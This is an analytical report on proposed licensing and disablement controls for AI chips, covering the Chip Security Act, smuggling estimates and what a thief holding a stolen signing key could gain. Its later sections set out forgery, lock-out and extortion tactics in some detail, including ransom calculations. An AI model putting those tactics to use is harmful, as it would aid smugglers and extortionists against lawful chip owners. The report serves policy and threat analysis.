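# Stolen licensing keys and stolen disablement keys for AI chips: what each thief gains and who is harmed

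## Licensing and disablement keys for AI chips

Licensing keys and disablement keys are secret numbers that would let a government or a chipmaker control AI chips after their sale. A thief who copied a licensing key could turn on chips without authorization, while a copied disablement key could be used to shut down chips that should be running, including other people's. No chipmaker is publicly known to sell AI chips with either kind of control today, so both thefts are hypothetical and apply to proposed designs.

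AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that run large AI models in data centers. The United States restricts which of them companies may export, above all to China, but export rules are much less effective once a chip is abroad. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5–7 billion, into China in 2024. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, acknowledged such smuggling at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. Most of the interest in licensing and disablement controls comes from this problem, because a chip that needs renewed permission to run is worth much less to a smuggler.

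### How a chip checks a message

Both controls depend on digital signatures. The issuer (the regulator, company or group that legitimately runs the control) generates two mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, and the chipmaker stores the public key in every chip. Whoever holds the private key can sign messages. A chip can use the public key to check that a signature matches its message, but not to create a new signature.

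In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The issuer wants to send the message 4, meaning "chip 4 may run". It raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The chip receives the message 4 with the signature 16, raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the chip accepts it. If somebody changes the message to 5 but leaves the signature alone, the calculation still gives 4, so the chip rejects the message.

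With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody is publicly known to have factored.

Taking a chip apart yields only the public key, which can't be used to forge signatures, so a forger has to steal the private key from the issuer. The chip checks only the signature, which is equally valid whether the issuer or a thief produced it. Because a thief needs only a copy of the key, the issuer may still have the original and not notice the theft.

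### The expiry-based switch and the halt command

With an expiry-based switch, a chip stops by itself unless it keeps receiving new licenses. A license here is a signed message that lets a chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. It differs from an export license, which a government grants to a seller.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of chip licensing in detail. At start-up, the chip searches its memory for an unused license with a valid signature. If it finds none, it reports an error and will not compute. If it finds one, it records the license as used, adds the license's allowance to an internal meter and works normally. The meter runs down with every tick of the chip's clock, and at zero the chip halts and searches for the next license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying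 Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a milder variant, in which a chip with an expired license might keep running at reduced capacity.

A chip that requires licenses shuts off when no new one arrives. A regulator can therefore stop it by withholding the next license, and the owner cannot keep it running by unplugging the network cable. Chips in data centers with no outside connection can still receive licenses, since the owner can send in the chips' identification numbers by email and carry the licenses back by hand. However, honest owners depend on a steady supply of licenses. Petrie suggests letting each chip store several so that a short gap does not interrupt work, but the stored licenses would also keep the chip running for a while after the regulator decides to stop it.

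With a halt command, by contrast, the chip runs indefinitely unless it receives a signed order to stop, so its owner ordinarily needs nothing from the issuer. But the order may never reach the chip if a smuggler keeps the hardware offline or filters its traffic. Although halt commands are meant for use against smugglers, they would therefore work best against connected chips whose owners have no reason to hide them.

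The licensing key signs licenses and the disablement key signs halt commands. A chip could use either design, or combine them.

### Who proposed these controls

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that export controls alone were working badly. It said that chips were already being smuggled, and that rules broad enough to stop the smuggling would hurt American chip firms and alienate partner countries. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed "operating licenses" instead. A security module on each data center chip would stop the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its license key, much as some office software stops when a subscription lapses. CNAS also envisioned later using the licenses to enforce international agreements on the training of large AI models.

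CNAS argued that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already contain much of the required technology. The iPhone, for example, uses on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized applications. These features mostly lack resistance to a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add it.

RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US government, published a report by Kulp and colleagues in the same year. Petrie credits that report and the CNAS report with the idea, which he calls offline licensing. In 2024 he asked how quickly a chipmaker could deliver it. He proposed using firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads first, so that even chips already sold could be updated. He estimated that a proof of concept would take roughly three months and a more robust version roughly six, but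 conceded that such estimates are hard to make without knowing the chips' internals.

That design also depends on a second key, which the chipmaker uses to sign the firmware. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the chip accepts the firmware because the chipmaker has signed it. Firmware-signing keys are already in use. NVIDIA's product brief for its H100 data center chip, which Petrie quotes, describes a component that authenticates the firmware before the chip may start.

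Petrie would prefer that the chipmaker not also issue the licenses, since a company might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. He also accepts that a firmware design remains vulnerable to physical tampering. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) addresses this weakness with a design that spreads thousands of independent "security blocks" across each new chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

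Whether a proposal is exposed to theft of a licensing key or of a disablement key depends on what the chip does when it receives no message, and the proposal's title can be misleading on this point. Petrie calls these designs off-switches, but his published firmware design has no "off" message, only permissions that expire.

### What NVIDIA says its chips contain

In August 2025, NVIDIA wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that any such feature would help hackers. NVIDIA was referring to controls that could disable a GPU remotely without the user's knowledge or consent, which most closely resemble a halt command.

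In December 2025 NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software, since named Fleet Intelligence, for operators of large GPU fleets. The software reports on power use, temperature, errors and configuration, but it cannot change how a GPU is set up or what it does. At the same time, NVIDIA repeated its denial, telling Reuters that no feature of its GPUs allows the company "or a remote actor" to disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

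On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, previously voluntary, for neoclouds (companies whose business is renting out AI computing power) based outside the United States, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. NVIDIA said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, spoke to one reseller with a hub in Malaysia who was ready to adopt it if that helped his customers win approval for their purchases. The announcement changes who must report but does not give NVIDIA a way to disable a chip.

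NVIDIA knows its own designs better than any outsider does, but it also has a commercial motive for its denial, because it stands to lose sales if foreign buyers doubt it. The denial also covers only what the chips contain now. A chip with no kill switch can still accept signed firmware, and if Petrie is right about the H100, a later update could add a license check to it. NVIDIA has restricted its own hardware before, when it limited cryptocurrency mining on some GPUs in 2021. Petrie thinks that limit was probably harder to build than offline licensing would be.

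### The Chip Security Act

The US measure closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Supporters then tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July it was due to be in the Senate's version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by the Office of Senator Banks. In late August, Semafor was still reporting White House opposition.

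On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill, and Scott's was the final approval they needed, Faisal reported. The defense bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one barring sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and one restricting chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, the combined bill had not been released, and neither chamber had passed it.

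Huizenga offered one full version of the Act for the House defense bill in June 2026, as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and negotiators may have altered it since. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, meaning a reliable way to verify whether anyone has diverted them illegally. Periodic on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company, or location checks over a network would qualify, so the mechanism need not be electronic. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to move chips, and that inspectors should arrive unannounced.

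The Act lists things that it does not direct the Commerce secretary to do, including requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). The text does not mention licenses that expire, but an expiry-based switch would surely count too, since a chip that halts when its license runs out has lost its functionality.

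This passage limits only what the Act orders the secretary to require, so it is weaker than the explicit ban on kill switches described by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act. A chipmaker could still voluntarily build either control, and another item in the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. The department would also have to study, in later years, ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of chips, which is roughly what licensing does. Still, the bill does not order anyone to mandate licensing keys or disablement keys.

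### Location checks and legal shutdown orders

The location checks that the Act contemplates only report where a chip is. In the network version, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometers away. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the practical accuracy at about 50 miles and stresses that a chip would keep working exactly as before even if someone moved it.

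Location checks can also use keys, but in these checks the chip signs its reply with its own private key and the server verifies the signature. A thief who extracted that key could lie about that one chip's location but could not use the key to start or stop any chip. A location report can lead to a shutdown only if some other control exists, such as a regulator that stops renewing licenses for chips found in the wrong country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats location verification and offline licensing as separate mechanisms.

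The industry has questioned whether even reporting is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, has since said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

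A US bill of July 2026 provides for legal orders to shut down AI models. Such an order requires a company to stop running or offering a particular model, and is enforced through courts and penalties. The chips that ran the model receive no signed message and can still be used for other work.

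## What a thief gains from a stolen licensing key

A thief with a copy of the licensing key can write licenses that pass every check a chip makes. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the trusted signing key as the governing authority, so after a theft both the thief and the original holder would count as authorities.

Stealing the key is also far more useful than tampering with chips. An attacker who tampers with the hardware in Petrie's 2025 design would have to defeat most of the security blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits around them, then start again on the next chip. A forged license needs no tampering and works on any chip that trusts the key. Petrie lists key theft as a threat to his design and says it would allow unlimited valid licenses and bypass the switch completely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al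 Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using licenses to pause dangerous AI training worldwide, and it also names forgery as a major risk.

### Forging a license

In Petrie's firmware design, a license is a small file with three pieces of information and a signature.

| Part of the license | What the chip checks | What a forger writes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | It matches this chip's own ID | The ID of the chip to be unlocked, which its owner can read out |
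| License ID | It is higher than the ID of any license the chip has already used | Any higher number |
| Allowed clock cycles | The number is reasonable (for example, not negative) | Almost any number |
| Signature | It fits the rest of the file and the regulator's public key | A valid signature, made with the stolen key |

The chip ID prevents an owner from using one license on thousands of chips, and the license ID prevents the owner from using it twice on the same chip. Neither check stops a thief who has the licensing key, because the thief can sign new licenses for each chip. Only the signature check would stop a forger, and the stolen key lets the thief produce valid signatures.

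Petrie's example license allows 10^15 cycles of the chip's clock. At 1.7 GHz (1.7 billion cycles per second), which is roughly the speed of a modern data center GPU, those cycles would last about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. The owner of a chip that runs constantly would therefore need about one such license a week.

A forger can grant a much larger allowance than the example's. A single license with 268 times that allowance would cover five years of constant running, or about 2.7 × 10^17 cycles. Petrie's checks include no stated upper limit. If the chip stores the allowance in a standard 64-bit format that permits negative numbers, the largest possible license would last about 170 years. A chipmaker could program the chip to reject any license for more than, say, 30 days, but this would barely inconvenience a thief, who would have to sign 61 files instead of one to cover the same five years.

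Restarts are a bigger problem for the thief, because a chip in this design loses the rest of its allowance when it powers off. Even a 170-year license lasts only until then, so the thief would have to supply one license per restart, each with a higher ID than the last. The chip must also keep a permanent record of the licenses it has used, and Petrie notes that the secure memory for this may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each license uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits can accept 100 licenses in its lifetime, whoever signed them. That would cover more than eight years of monthly restarts or a little over three months of daily ones.

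The thief can do this work in advance by collecting chip IDs, signing several years' worth of licenses, sending off the files and disappearing. The thief might not even need to copy the key. Petrie's later paper recommends keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing the key. With the firmware design, an intruder who controlled that device for one afternoon could sign enough licenses to keep thousands of chips running for years.

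### Signing a fresh number every time

Petrie's 2025 design makes it impossible to sign licenses in advance, because each security block generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a license with a signature on that number. The block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises with each valid license and falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops the small circuit it controls, such as a switch that routes data, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

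A thief who wanted to keep such chips running would have to sign many numbers. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day, or 2,000 signatures a day for every chip. For 10,000 chips, that comes to 20 million a day, or about 230 per second, which one ordinary server could handle. Sending out a chip's random numbers takes only about 10 kilobytes.

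The thief has to keep issuing forged licenses, because customers who lose contact with the thief would lose the use of their chips when their current licenses expire, within hours or days. This makes the forgery a subscription service, which gives the thief a steady income and the ability to cut off anyone who stops paying, much as the regulator was supposed to be able to cut off chips. But the continuing contact also gives investigators many more chances to trace the messages or payments, and if they seize the thief's server, all the customers' chips could stop working.

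Petrie's security block adds "a specified amount" to its allowance for each valid license, but he does not say whether the license or the circuit sets that amount. How often customers must come back depends on which it is. If the license sets it, a thief could grant several years at once, and the customer would need new signatures only after a restart. If the circuit sets it, the customer has to return on schedule.

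Some firmware designs would have a similar effect. Petrie suggests that chips without secure memory generate a request containing random data each time they start, which the regulator then signs. A thief would have to sign one request per restart, rather than thousands per day.

If the thief publishes the key, none of this matters, because anyone could then sign the numbers from their own chips without a service. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the chip's wiring, so the issuer could not replace it, and chips with that key would stay unlocked permanently. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and requiring a quorum of keys so that no single stolen key is enough.

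### Three ways to use the key

A thief could use the key to run chips, to sell licenses, or to sell chips that appear not to need any.

A company or government agency that cannot get licenses legally would have reason to use a stolen key to run its own chips. Petrie (2025) considers a clandestine project with a budget of about $1 billion, and aims to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. With a stolen key, such a project would not have to break into the hardware, but it would still have to acquire the chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). At $30,000 apiece, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. If each drew 700 watts, the rated maximum for one version of the H100, they would need 7 megawatts of power before cooling. The project would also need a data center and people to run it.

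A thief who sells licenses doesn't need chips, power or a building, because the customers supply them. Each additional license costs the thief almost nothing. Similar products are already sold legally. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that customers can buy licenses that unlock certain functions of Intel chips, under a scheme called Intel On Demand. A seller of forged licenses would have to find customers who already own locked chips and persuade them that the licenses work. Customers could check by trying a license on one chip. However, they would have to send the seller their chip IDs or random numbers, and a list of chip IDs would be useful evidence if the police found it.

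The thief, or a dealer working with the thief, could buy chips that are cheap because no regulator will license them, load them with forged licenses, and sell them as license-free. The chips might be smuggled or stolen, or the regulator might have stopped renewing their licenses. This can earn more per chip than selling licenses alone, since the dealer keeps the whole difference in price between a useless chip and a working one. But the dealer needs money to buy stock and often a way to get it across borders. The buyers need never learn about the stolen key, because the dealer can claim to have disabled the license check.

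This third business suits the firmware design, in which the dealer can load years of licenses before delivery. It works badly with the 2025 design, because every chip arrives with its allowance at zero. The dealer would have to include a signing service with the chip or hide a copy of the key in the server, where the buyer might find it and become a competitor.

Current prices give some idea of what these businesses could earn. NVIDIA's B300 servers are for sale in China for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). This implies a US price of roughly $600,000 and a markup of about $2.8 million, which goes to the smugglers and dealers. If the servers also needed forged licenses, the thief would be the only source of them and could probably demand a large part of that markup.

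The $3.4 million is an asking price, and the highest one reported. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put resale prices at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. But even old chips can be valuable when supply is short. In June, James's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) reported that servers with NVIDIA's A100, a chip then five years old, had tripled in price in China to as much as $82,000. A key that unlocked only one old batch of chips might therefore be worth money for years.

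### Why the thief would keep quiet

Forged licenses leave few traces because a chip behaves exactly as it would with a genuine license, and smuggled chips do not normally send reports to anyone.

The issuer's own records may be its best way to detect the theft. Petrie suggests that before granting a chip more licenses, regulators could require a signed report from the chip showing which ones it has used. If the regulator has issued 12 licenses for a chip and the chip reports having used number 40, somebody has forged one. A careful thief would therefore forge licenses mainly for chips that the regulator never expects to hear from again. Dealers advertising large numbers of working smuggled chips would also be a sign that somebody had found a way around licensing, since smuggled chips would be worth little if it worked.

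Discovering the theft would not switch off the chips that the thief had already unlocked. With the firmware design, the chipmaker could release an update containing a new public key, but the thief's customers would have good reason not to install it. With the 2025 design, nobody can change the key in a finished chip. The thief would lose future business, however. The chipmaker would give new chips a new key, and the government might stop exports of the old ones, so the supply of chips that the stolen key could unlock would run out.

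An organization that runs its own chips can keep the theft secret most easily, since it does not need to tell outsiders. A thief who sells licenses has to find customers, and any of them might talk. Publishing the key would give up both secrecy and income, so it would appeal mainly to someone who wants the licensing system to fail, such as a political opponent or a hostile government.

### What the key does not give

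A stolen licensing key does not let the thief run programs on other people's chips or read their data. Honest owners may never hear about the theft. They continue to receive genuine licenses, because the regulator still has the original key unless the thief destroyed it.

The key also doesn't let the thief switch off other people's chips. A license adds to a chip's allowance, and the rule against negative numbers prevents a forger from using one to subtract. The firmware design has a weak point in the license ID. A forged license with the highest possible ID and an allowance of one cycle would pass every check in Petrie's list. A chip that used it would halt almost at once and would then reject every genuine license, because their IDs would be too low. But the thief would first have to load that license onto someone else's chip, and the licensing key provides no way to do that.

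### How many customers there might be

Smuggling is the best available evidence of demand because it shows how many chips people already buy despite the rules. In October 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an interview titled *Should We Track AI Chips?* Tavenner's introduction cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

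Epoch AI, a research group, made a similar estimate of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to almost 1.1 million. It used two methods. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, about 157,000 in all, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it estimated how many dealers operate in China and how much each one sells. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter is detected, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

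Trade statistics also point to large-scale smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China.

NVIDIA has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provide roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that they provide about a third of China's, and that share matters more to a thief looking for customers.

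These buyers paid for chips that run without a license, so the figures do not directly measure demand for forged licenses. If every chip needed a license, some buyers would pay for a smuggled chip and a forged license, while others would turn to Chinese-made chips. Renting computing power abroad has become harder since a US rule curbing Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026), sellers have since offered thousands of B300s meant for data centers serving Chinese customers. The rule may therefore have increased both demand for smuggled chips and the supply of chips that smugglers could buy.

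A thief would also find a sales network already in place. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and brokers, and notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. CNAS (2025) added up the stock that Chinese online sellers claimed to have in December 2024 and got about 100,000 H100 chips, but warned that the data was patchy and probably unreliable. Stan reports that one vendor in Shenzhen says he sells to Russians and Iranians as well as Chinese buyers.

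### Is the loss bounded?

There is a good argument that a stolen licensing key can do only limited harm. AI chips today do not need licenses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that on-chip controls are at "low technological readiness", without a working prototype. The worst a thief can do to a licensing system is make it useless, which would lead to a situation much like the present one, in which smugglers already operate.

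The argument assumes that governments would allow the same exports with licensing as without it, but one of the main attractions of licensing is that they might allow more. Petrie suggests that chipmakers could have an incentive to build licensing into their chips if it let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. He also proposes relaxing export controls on the chips if researchers look for serious flaws in the system and find none. If a government relied on licenses like this, a stolen key would unlock chips that it would not otherwise have let out of the country.

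Suppose, for illustration, that a country obtains 100,000 smuggled chips a year. Licensing makes those chips useless until somebody steals the key. The country then has 100,000 uncontrolled chips, the same as before licensing began. But if the exporting government, trusting the licenses, had also approved the sale of 400,000 chips to buyers it used to refuse, the theft would leave the country with 500,000 chips that the regulator cannot stop, five times as many as without licensing.

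How much this matters depends on how far governments would relax their rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* says that governments might need extremely high confidence in chip controls before rolling back export rules, and would probably want other layers of defense as well. The paper considers it more feasible that chip controls would make governments less likely to extend the rules to additional countries. Even then, some chips would go to places that would not otherwise have received them. The United States is currently tightening its rules, so the bounded-loss argument would probably hold for a licensing system introduced now only as an extra safeguard. The argument would weaken with every export that a government approved because of the licenses.

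This problem is worse if the government doesn't know about the theft, because it would keep approving exports of chips that the thief could unlock. Once it found out, it could stop approving exports, but it could not lock the chips already exported again.

Governments might rely on licensing for more than exports. Countries that joined the worldwide pause that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would hold back their own AI development in the belief that licensing kept the others from secretly continuing, and without it they might never have agreed to stop. A country with a stolen key could continue, and might overtake the rest while they kept to the agreement.

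## What a thief gains from a stolen disablement key

A stolen disablement key lets the thief stop other people's chips, or credibly threaten to, but it doesn't unlock any. The thief therefore gains only if somebody will pay to avoid a stoppage or if the stoppage itself is useful. The thief also has to get a forged halt command onto the chip without the owner's help, whereas a buyer of forged licenses will load them willingly.

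### From signature to stopped chip

Petrie's published designs have no halt command, so the details of one are partly guesswork. A practical command would probably specify which chips must stop and for how long, and include a serial number so that nobody could record an old command and resend it. The issuer would sign all of this with the disablement key. To stop a chip, a forged command must reach it, pass its checks and keep it from restarting.

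A thief who has the key can easily pass the checks by filling in the chip IDs, choosing a long duration and a high serial number, and signing the command. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes circuits that slow an AI chip down on command. Ma and Forzani expect the signature check to take up most of the response time. Their switch then acts within a single clock cycle, less than a billionth of a second on a modern data center GPU, so the owner has no time to react once a forged command arrives.

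Getting a disablement message to a chip is harder than creating one with the stolen key. AI chips have no network connection of their own, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A message has to pass through the owner's network and then through the server that houses the chip, and the disablement key doesn't give access to either. The thief might hijack a server that the chips regularly contact for instructions, bribe an employee or break into the owner's network.

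But if the chip checks only the signature, a thief can send commands by any of these routes. An issuer that expects some owners to block its commands would want chips to accept commands by many routes and to ask for new commands often, but both measures would also help a thief.

Whether the chip stays off depends on where it stores the command. If it uses ordinary memory, the owner can clear the command by restarting the chip, and the thief has to send another. If it uses permanent memory, the chip stays off until the halt expires or it receives a signed order to resume. The issuer normally still has the original key and can sign that order, but the thief can then send a new halt command.

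If serial numbers work like the license IDs in Petrie's firmware design, the thief can use the highest possible number, and the chip will then reject everything the issuer sends. A chipmaker could prevent this by giving resume orders a separate key. More simply, the owner can load the issuer's resume order by hand and block all further commands.

### Halting, slowing and destroying chips

A temporary halt leaves the chip intact but interrupts its work, and a thief could disrupt a large training run by halting only a few chips. Thousands of chips in such a run constantly exchange results, so stopping a few can hold up all the others until the operator brings in spares and restarts from the last saved copy. If the operator saves a copy every four hours, each interruption also wipes out an average of two hours of work on every chip in the run.

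The thief may also be able to slow chips down without stopping them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its license expires. If a command could trigger the same drop, a day's work would take 100 days.

A permanent halt would require a chip that can damage itself. The same paper describes a design by Petrie and colleagues that blows microscopic fuses in a chip when its enclosure detects physical intrusion, not when the chip receives a message. An issuer might want to blow the fuses by command, so that no smuggler could restart the chip. But a thief with the key could then destroy other people's chips, and the issuer could not restore them with any signed message.

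The thief could also target a single company or country. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, imagines a regulator cutting off a single batch of diverted chips. The regulator would need records of which chips went where, and the same records would help a thief target a particular company. Without them, the thief could deliver a command that applies to every chip only inside the target's network.

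If the thief halts only a few chips at a time, the operator might mistake this for ordinary hardware failures, which are common in large clusters. The operator might replace dozens of chips before suspecting forged commands, unless each chip logs the commands it executes.

A thief can threaten to stop an owner's chips without stopping any. The threat can work even if the thief cannot reach those chips, as long as the owner is not sure they are out of reach.

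### Why law-abiding owners are easiest to reach

Petrie's 2025 design uses expiry because, according to Petrie, there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

Some lawful owners' chips are also hard to reach. CSIS notes that many data centers sit behind firewalls, have only intermittent internet access or deliberately have none. Whoever sends a command may not learn whether it worked. Large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that sends no reply could be halted, smuggled or switched off.

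A stolen disablement key also wouldn't work on older chips that have no governance features, because they would not respond to a halt command from either the issuer or a thief. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that such chips will stay in use long after new ones have these features.

The owners most exposed to a forged command are those who have new, connected chips, install updates and follow the rules. Suppose a million chips accept halt commands, of which smugglers have 50,000 and the rest are lawfully owned. Commands reach 90% of the lawful chips but only 10% of the smuggled ones. An issuer that tries to halt all the smuggled chips stops 5,000, while a thief who tries to halt all the lawful ones stops 855,000.

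The gap could be smaller in practice, because some users of smuggled chips sell AI services online and cannot disconnect completely. But they can filter out messages meant for the chips while letting customers' traffic through. A lawful owner could do this too, but a regulator who relied on halt commands would probably forbid it, leaving owners who comply exposed to the thief's commands.

One option under the Chip Security Act could also give a thief a way to reach chips. Exported chips would answer a trusted server over a network so that the server could check their location. This would not let anyone disable a chip, but if the chips also accepted halt commands, a thief might be able to send those commands over the same connection. Critics cited by CSIS warn that any chip that "calls home" gives attackers a new opening for surveillance or sabotage.

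### Holding chips hostage

An extortionist first has to show that the threat is real. With a signing key, the thief can do this easily, without revealing the key or interfering with any chip, by signing a short statement, such as the victim's name and today's date, and sending it to the victim. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature as a chip would and confirm that the sender can use the disablement key.

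This proves that the thief has the key, but not that the thief can deliver a command to the chips. A cautious owner might wait to pay until one of its own chips stops. Either demonstration also reveals the theft. If the owner tells the issuer, the issuer can begin re-keying, making the chips reject the old key and trust a new one. A thief who wants money therefore has to trigger re-keying, or at least risk it, before being paid.

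The owner then has to compare the ransom with the loss from waiting. Suppose all of an owner's chips are off and the issuer needs 10 days to restore them without the thief's cooperation. An owner who refuses to pay loses 10 days of work. If paying were certain to restore the chips at once, the owner should pay at most the value of that work. In general, the limit is the loss per day multiplied by the expected number of days until recovery.

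The limit falls as recovery gets closer. After six days, only four days of work are left to save, so a payment is worth at most four days' losses. This gives the thief a reason to set short deadlines. The limit can rise if the owner learns that recovery will take longer than expected. The owner can lower it by moving work to chips the thief cannot reach.

A thief who has been paid can still use the key to halt the same chips again until the issuer re-keys them. Deleting one copy doesn't prove that the key is gone, since there may be others. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 60% chance that the thief will leave the chips alone as promised, and a 40% chance that the thief will halt them again for the full 10 days. Paying then saves six days of work on average, so the most it makes sense to pay falls from 10 days' losses to six.

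A thief can extort even less by threatening to halt chips than by halting them. Suppose the chips are still running, a halt would lose the owner ten days of work, and the owner thinks the thief has a 50% chance of carrying out the threat if refused. Refusing then loses five days of work on average. Paying still leaves a 40% chance of a halt, which loses four days on average. Because paying saves only one day of work on average, the owner should pay no more than one day's losses. A thief who wants more has to stop some chips, be unusually convincing, or build a reputation for keeping promises, which is hard with a key that may work only once.

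A thief who threatens to destroy the chips permanently can demand a larger ransom, because the owner would lose the hardware as well as the work it could have done before replacements arrived. But the thief can only demand payment for chips that still work, since blowing a chip's fuses destroys it for good.

The thief could demand money from many owners at once. If one of them paid for the key's destruction, all the others would benefit, so each would have a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Selling each owner a separate promise to spare its chips would be easier. The thief could also demand money from the issuer, which might pay more than any single owner because it has to consider everyone's losses and its own reputation. However, the issuer would also be best placed to spend the money on faster re-keying instead.

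### How long recovery might take

The best published comparison is *Smart meter security*, a 2011 survey in which Anderson and Fuloria considered what would happen if an attacker used the remote off switches in a country's electricity meters. They thought utility contractors might need a year or more to visit every house and re-key or replace the meters, and that the government would probably let any competent person short-circuit the disabled meters in the meantime.

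AI chips should be quicker to restore than electricity meters in one respect, because thousands of them sit together in data centers with technicians on site. If the public key is in the firmware and a halted chip can still load an update, re-keying might take days. But an electrician can bypass a meter with a piece of wire, while a chipmaker who wants to stop smugglers will try to make a halted chip impossible to bypass. To the extent that the chipmaker succeeds, lawful owners will have fewer options in an emergency.

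Owners might not have to wait for re-keying. If they can block forged commands and load genuine resume orders by hand, their chips could be running again within hours, even though the thief still has a working key. Owners would then have little reason to pay a ransom. The issuer could give owners emergency instructions in advance for disconnecting their chips from the command system, but a smuggler could follow the same instructions to keep smuggled chips from being disabled.

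### Thieves who do not want money

What the victim will pay limits the ransom, but a thief who wants damage or delay does not need to negotiate, collect a payment or leave the victim any reason to cooperate. A rival may value a ten-day delay more than the owner would pay to avoid it, for example if two companies are racing to finish a model or if a government needs its computers during a war. Anderson and Fuloria considered hostile states, environmental activists and organized criminals as possible attackers on electricity meters. Of these, probably only the criminals would want a ransom.

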